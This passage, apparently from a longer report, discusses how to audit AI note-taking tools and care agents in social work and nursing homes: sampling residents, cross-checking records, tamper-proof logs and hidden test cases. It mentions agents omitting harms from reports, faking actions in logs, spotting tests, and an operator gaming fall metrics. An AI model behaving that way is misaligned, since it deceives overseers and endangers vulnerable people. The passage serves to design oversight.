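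Automatic checking helps with only part of this. Yang and colleagues' detector, which reads a report alongside the log, caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra, simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same material, caught 60 percent. The detector can show that an agent never opened the fifth research plan. But if the agent read all five and recommended a bad one, its report of what it did is accurate, and nothing in the log contradicts the recommendation.

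## How should an AI agent be judged when the people it serves cannot check its report?

Social workers, doctors and nurses already use AI tools to write records about the people in their care. Most known errors were found because someone who had been in the room read the note and saw that it was wrong. When an agent looks after small children or people with advanced dementia, there will often be nobody who can do this. Its reports need checking against records that neither the agent nor its operator controls, and against the condition of randomly chosen people in its care.

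### Errors in social workers' notes

A transcription tool records a meeting, and a language model turns the recording into a case note or an assessment. In 2025, 85 UK councils used the same tool, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*. Imogen Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The institute studied 17 councils and held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. One of its researchers, Oliver Bruff, described the results in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

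The worst error interviewees described was a note recording signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the meeting. Other notes contained wrong names, or focused on the weather and the family's pets when the social worker needed an account of the parents' rows that were distressing the child. One social worker called her tool's wording about children in her care horrific and spent a lot of time correcting it.

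The social workers caught these errors themselves. None thought they were missing any, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been more careful than their colleagues, but people are also poor judges of what they have missed. Some social workers checked every line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time, while others skimmed the note for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system. Nobody knows how many errors remain in the records, because most councils evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

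The government published its first guidance on AI across adult and children's social care in November 2026. The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), also relies on time savings. Its main example is a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63 percent, but the announcement gives no error rate. The pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. A person with a third of the time may leave out what matters most to her, and the note could still be an accurate record of what she said.

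AI note-taking tools should be compared with the notes that busy people write themselves, which are often poor. Parker thinks AI notes may be as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. The English teams that Sue White's group observed had left most of the assessment form blank. For *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four South Korean social workers an AI scribe for two weeks of home care for older people, and the workers reported that it picked up information they had missed in interviews.

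The public wants a person to check an AI's notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) studies attitudes to these tools in social care. In an experiment that Jed Meers described at the CELCIS webinar, English carers were randomly assigned one of three accounts of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI took the notes and a social worker checked them. The third did not mention a check. Carers who read the third account gave much lower ratings on nearly every question. But the second group read only that a check had happened, so a two-minute skim would presumably raise trust as much as an hour's careful reading.

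Patients in the health service do some of the checking. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, began researching AI scribes after patients reported that the scribes were putting errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). One patient was led to believe she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from her test result (Stanciuc, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, 2026). Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

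Those patients could object because they knew what had happened in the consultation, but a man with advanced dementia who received the same letter could not. A clinician's check is not a reliable substitute for the patient's. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool had put false diagnoses into an NHS patient's record, although the rules for such tools required a clinician to review the output first.

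### Suggested answers on the nursing-home form

American nursing homes have started to use AI to help complete the MDS. The software searches a resident's records and suggests an answer, and a nurse accepts or rejects it. The nurse still has to certify the final answer.

People in the industry doubt that nurses will keep checking the suggestions. Vincent Fedele, of the consulting firm Zimmet Healthcare, says in *AI in MDS* (Connole, 2026) that "in a matter of weeks, the nurse accepts the suggestion as fact". The firm's chief executive, Zimmet, writes in *RAI for the RAI* that the firm was building a tool that placed suggestions inside the form, but stopped after a court convicted a nurse in a case involving automated health records. The firm now sells software that sends alerts outside the form, so it gains if customers distrust its rivals' design. Neither source gives a measured error rate.

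Zimmet's alerts flag conditions that affect a home's payment. Any such tool could distort the form even if every alert were correct, because it would remind nurses about conditions that bring in money but never about a fall they had left out. Some homes in the schizophrenia cases had similar software.

The nearest measurements come from a similar task, answering questions about patients' records for a clinical registry, a database of treatments and outcomes. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested a model on 232 such questions. Of its 4,214 answers, 87 percent exactly matched the answer that two human abstractors had settled on, and 9 percent were wrong. The model declined to answer only 1 percent of the time. The humans had agreed with each other on about 98 percent of answers before comparing notes. The model averaged 96 percent on questions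 about medications and simple events but 62 percent on the timing of events. Timing matters for falls because the MDS requires a count of those since the last assessment.

In German nursing homes, a language model sorted 219 entries in residents' care records under a set of indicators (*Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care*). Expert reviewers rejected 10 percent of its suggestions about mobility and daily life and 21 percent of those about medical history. Because they were judging the model's suggestions, the true error rates could be higher if Fedele is right that people tend to accept ready-made answers.

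### Check residents as well as incidents

Waiting for errors to show up is a poor way to judge an AI agent in care. England's care regulator, the CQC, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that people sometimes discover an AI mistake only after it has harmed somebody. Auditing the incidents an agent reports is little better, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

An AI agent monitors 200 nursing-home residents. It reads room sensors, call-bell records and staff notes, and each quarter it reports how many residents came to harm. This quarter it reports three, but the true number is ten. An auditor reads the three incident reports, finds them accurate and passes the agent. The seven missing cases are among the other 197 residents, whom she has not checked.

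Suppose she picks 30 of the 197 at random and examines them. The chance that she misses all seven is

(167 ÷ 197) × (166 ÷ 196) × … × (161 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.31

The first fraction is the chance that one harmed resident is among the 167 she did not pick. The second is the chance that the next one is too, and so on for all seven. She therefore has about a 0.69 chance of finding at least one missed harm.

| Residents examined, out of 197 | Chance of finding a missed harm if examinations always detect it | Chance if they detect half |
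|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69% | 43% |
| 60 | 92.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% |

The middle column assumes that each of the ten residents suffered one harm and that an examination always detects it. The last column is more realistic for a bruise that has faded. The auditor must also draw her sample from a list that the agent does not keep, such as the record of who pays for a place, because the agent could leave residents off its own list.

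If the auditor examined 30 people and found no missed harms, that would prove little. Even if the agent had missed 17 harms, she would find none of them about one time in twenty. But if the agent misses seven harms every quarter and she examines 30 new people each quarter, the chance that she finds nothing all year is below 1 percent.

Each missed harm has only a 15 percent chance of being in a sample of 30. That would not have deterred the provider in the earlier exposure model, where omissions stopped benefiting it once the chance of exposure reached 20 percent. The auditor is much more likely to expose a pattern of omissions than any one of them, so a regulator should penalize the pattern. The penalty should fall on the company that runs the agent, since the agent may not respond to a fine.

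### A second record for each outcome

Examining people is slow and can distress them, so an auditor should first look for records that already exist. These are some that could check an agent in a nursing home or a social-work office:

| What the agent reports | Record made by somebody else | What that record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious falls | Hospital bills | Injuries that never reach a hospital |
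| Drugs | The pharmacy's supply records | Whether the resident took them |
| Hours of care | Payroll | What staff did in those hours |
| A parent's words in a meeting | The original audio | Gestures, and anything said off the recording |
| Loneliness | None | Everything |

Two records from inside the same organization are less independent but can still differ. Graham and colleagues used a program to search clinic notes in veterans' homes and found 154,165 falls, compared with 16,356 in the MDS. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the MDS item they used covers only the 30 days before each assessment. By a fairer measure, the MDS recorded 30 percent of the falls found in the notes. About a quarter of the falls in the MDS were missing from the notes, so neither record was complete.

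### Who picks the checker

The operator of an agent should not choose who checks it. In January 2026, NHS England listed 19 AI note-taking suppliers that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements (Healthwatch North Yorkshire, *AI in NHS care*, 2026). Self-certification may be a reasonable first filter, but it shows only what the supplier is willing to claim.

UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, faced accusations that its home-visit programme produced inflated diagnoses to increase its Medicare payments. In July 2026 it announced that an external audit had found support in patients' medical records for almost 97 percent of the diagnoses (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). How much weight that figure deserves depends on who chose the reviewers and who drew the sample. The audit also started from diagnoses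 the company had reported. That is a sensible way to look for invented diagnoses, but the same method applied to an AI agent's report would miss every harm the agent had left out.

Regulators could copy the pollution experiment in Gujarat, in which someone other than the plant chose and paid the auditor, and others repeated some of the measurements. CMS already re-inspects some nursing homes within 60 days of a state inspection and compares the results, though it told states in May 2026 to expect fewer federal checks this fiscal year, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*.

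A second AI model is a cheap way to check the first. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), two models read scanned memory tests, and a person looks only at the pages on which they disagree. The person therefore checks the pages most likely to contain errors, but never sees an error that both models make in the same way. Such errors may be common if the operator picks two models with similar training. Having the person also check a random sample of the pages on which the models agreed would show how common they are.

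### Reports that look too good

As with nursing homes' published fall rates, an unusually low number of reported harms is a reason to look more closely.

Suppose 100 sites have 200 residents each, and every resident has a 5 percent chance of harm in a quarter, so the average site has ten harmed residents. At 95 sites the agent reports every harm, and at the other five it misses 70 percent of them. The chance of three or fewer reported harms is about 0.9 percent at a site with full reporting and about 65 percent at a site with missing reports. On average, about four sites will report three or fewer harms, and about three of those will have missing reports.

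An auditor who visited only the four sites with the best figures would find most of the sites that misreport most, but about one of the four would simply have had a good quarter. A low figure should therefore prompt an examination, not a penalty, just as suspicious scores in Chicago's schools prompted a retest.

The method has two weaknesses. A site with healthier residents will have fewer harms every quarter, so auditors need a measure of frailty that the agent did not supply. An operator that knows the rule can also aim for a report of eight, so some visits must stay random.

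### What the logs can settle

There is a strong argument for skipping most of this and relying on the agent's log. A hospital bill exists only if an injury was bad enough to need hospital care, whereas a log can cover every alarm and message for all 200 residents. Software can read the whole log, so there is no need to sample or to examine frail people. A log can also help show whether the reporter knew, which the hospital bills left open. If a fall alarm reached the agent at 2:14 a.m. and its report counts no fall, the agent had the information, whatever the reason for the omission.

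Checking the report against the log works well for showing whether the agent reported what it took in, but it cannot show what happened to a resident outside the agent's view. Suppose a woman cracks a rib falling in her bathroom, which has no sensor, and gets herself back to bed. The bed sensor records that she was away for twelve minutes, and the agent reports a quiet night. That report matches the log exactly and will pass every automatic check. The evidence of the fall is that she winces when somebody helps her dress.

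AI scribes already have this limit. *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes a review which warns that clinically important non-verbal signs may never reach the note. The University of Edinburgh (2026), where the review's lead author Lucas Seuren works, adds that losing patients' own stories could further disadvantage marginalized people.

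A log must also be kept long enough for someone to check it. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), which covers a warning by the legal charity JUSTICE, reports that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a council cites a parent's suicidal thoughts as a reason to remove a child and the parent denies having mentioned them, the court cannot listen to the conversation once the audio is gone. Deletion also lets a parent dispute an accurate note, knowing that nobody can disprove the claim. Court documents already often contain text from social workers' transcription tools, according to a lecture on family justice published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

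Family courts increasingly receive recordings that parents made of social workers, often secretly, partly because the parents do not trust the written notes (Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court*). These recordings are independent of the social workers' notes, but a baby or a person with advanced dementia cannot make one.

The agent should be able to add to its log only by acting, because METR found faked actions in some logs of OpenAI's agents. Neither the agent nor its operator should be able to edit or delete the log. Keeping audio of family meetings for years intrudes on families' privacy, and JUSTICE wants judges, social workers and the people affected by care decisions to help decide how long to keep it.

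### One fault at every site

An auditor can test an AI agent on a case with a known answer, but can rarely stage a fall in a nursing home to see whether the night nurse records it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations, 57 of them mock, through three commercial AI scribes. In one test, a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then changed her mind and chose a wrist brace. The scribe recorded the splint as applied, an error the test could detect without relying on a patient to notice it.

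Cases with known answers work best if the agent cannot tell them from real ones, since AI models increasingly recognize tests. An auditor could add an invented resident to the live feed and record a fall for her in the third week.

An auditor can compare nursing homes because they differ in how much they leave out, but copies of an AI agent may all share the same fault. If 85 councils use the same tool and it drops the same kind of remark everywhere, their records will all look alike, and a search for reports that look too good would find nothing.

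Faults shared by every site take fewer checks to find, though. If a tool introduces an error into one record in 20 at every site, 60 records drawn at random across all sites have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. To check 85 separate organizations equally well, an auditor would need 60 records from each, or 5,100. Once the shared fault is found, one correction could fix it at every site.

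That arithmetic assumes that the fault affects everybody equally. Bruff pointed out that transcription tools can work less well for people who have strong accents or speech impediments, or whose first language is not English. If one person in 50 has a speech impediment, a sample of 60 will include about one, and an auditor will learn almost nothing about how well the tool works for that group. She should sample the group separately, because its members will also find it hardest to complain.

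### Comfort and loneliness

Some of what matters most in care leaves no independent record to check an agent's report against. Loneliness does not produce a Medicare claim, and a resident who is cold, frightened or bored may look the same on every sensor as one who is content. An agent could still report a figure, such as 40 minutes of conversation per resident per day. The log would confirm it, but the residents might be as lonely as before.

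Asking the people an agent serves is the best available check, but someone other than the agent should ask, since residents may not want to complain to the agent that answers their call bell. The pain study described earlier suggests relying on residents' own answers even when their cognitive impairment is moderate. When it is severe, an independent observer sitting in the lounge at unannounced times is probably better than an interview.

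Neither method gives a precise number, so comfort is likely to remain one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's unmeasured tasks. An operator whose fee depends on reported falls could reduce falls by having its agent discourage residents from getting up, and nothing in the reports would count against it. If regulators cannot check comfort, they should keep payments tied to falls small, and the operator should report comfort as unknown until somebody has asked residents or watched them.
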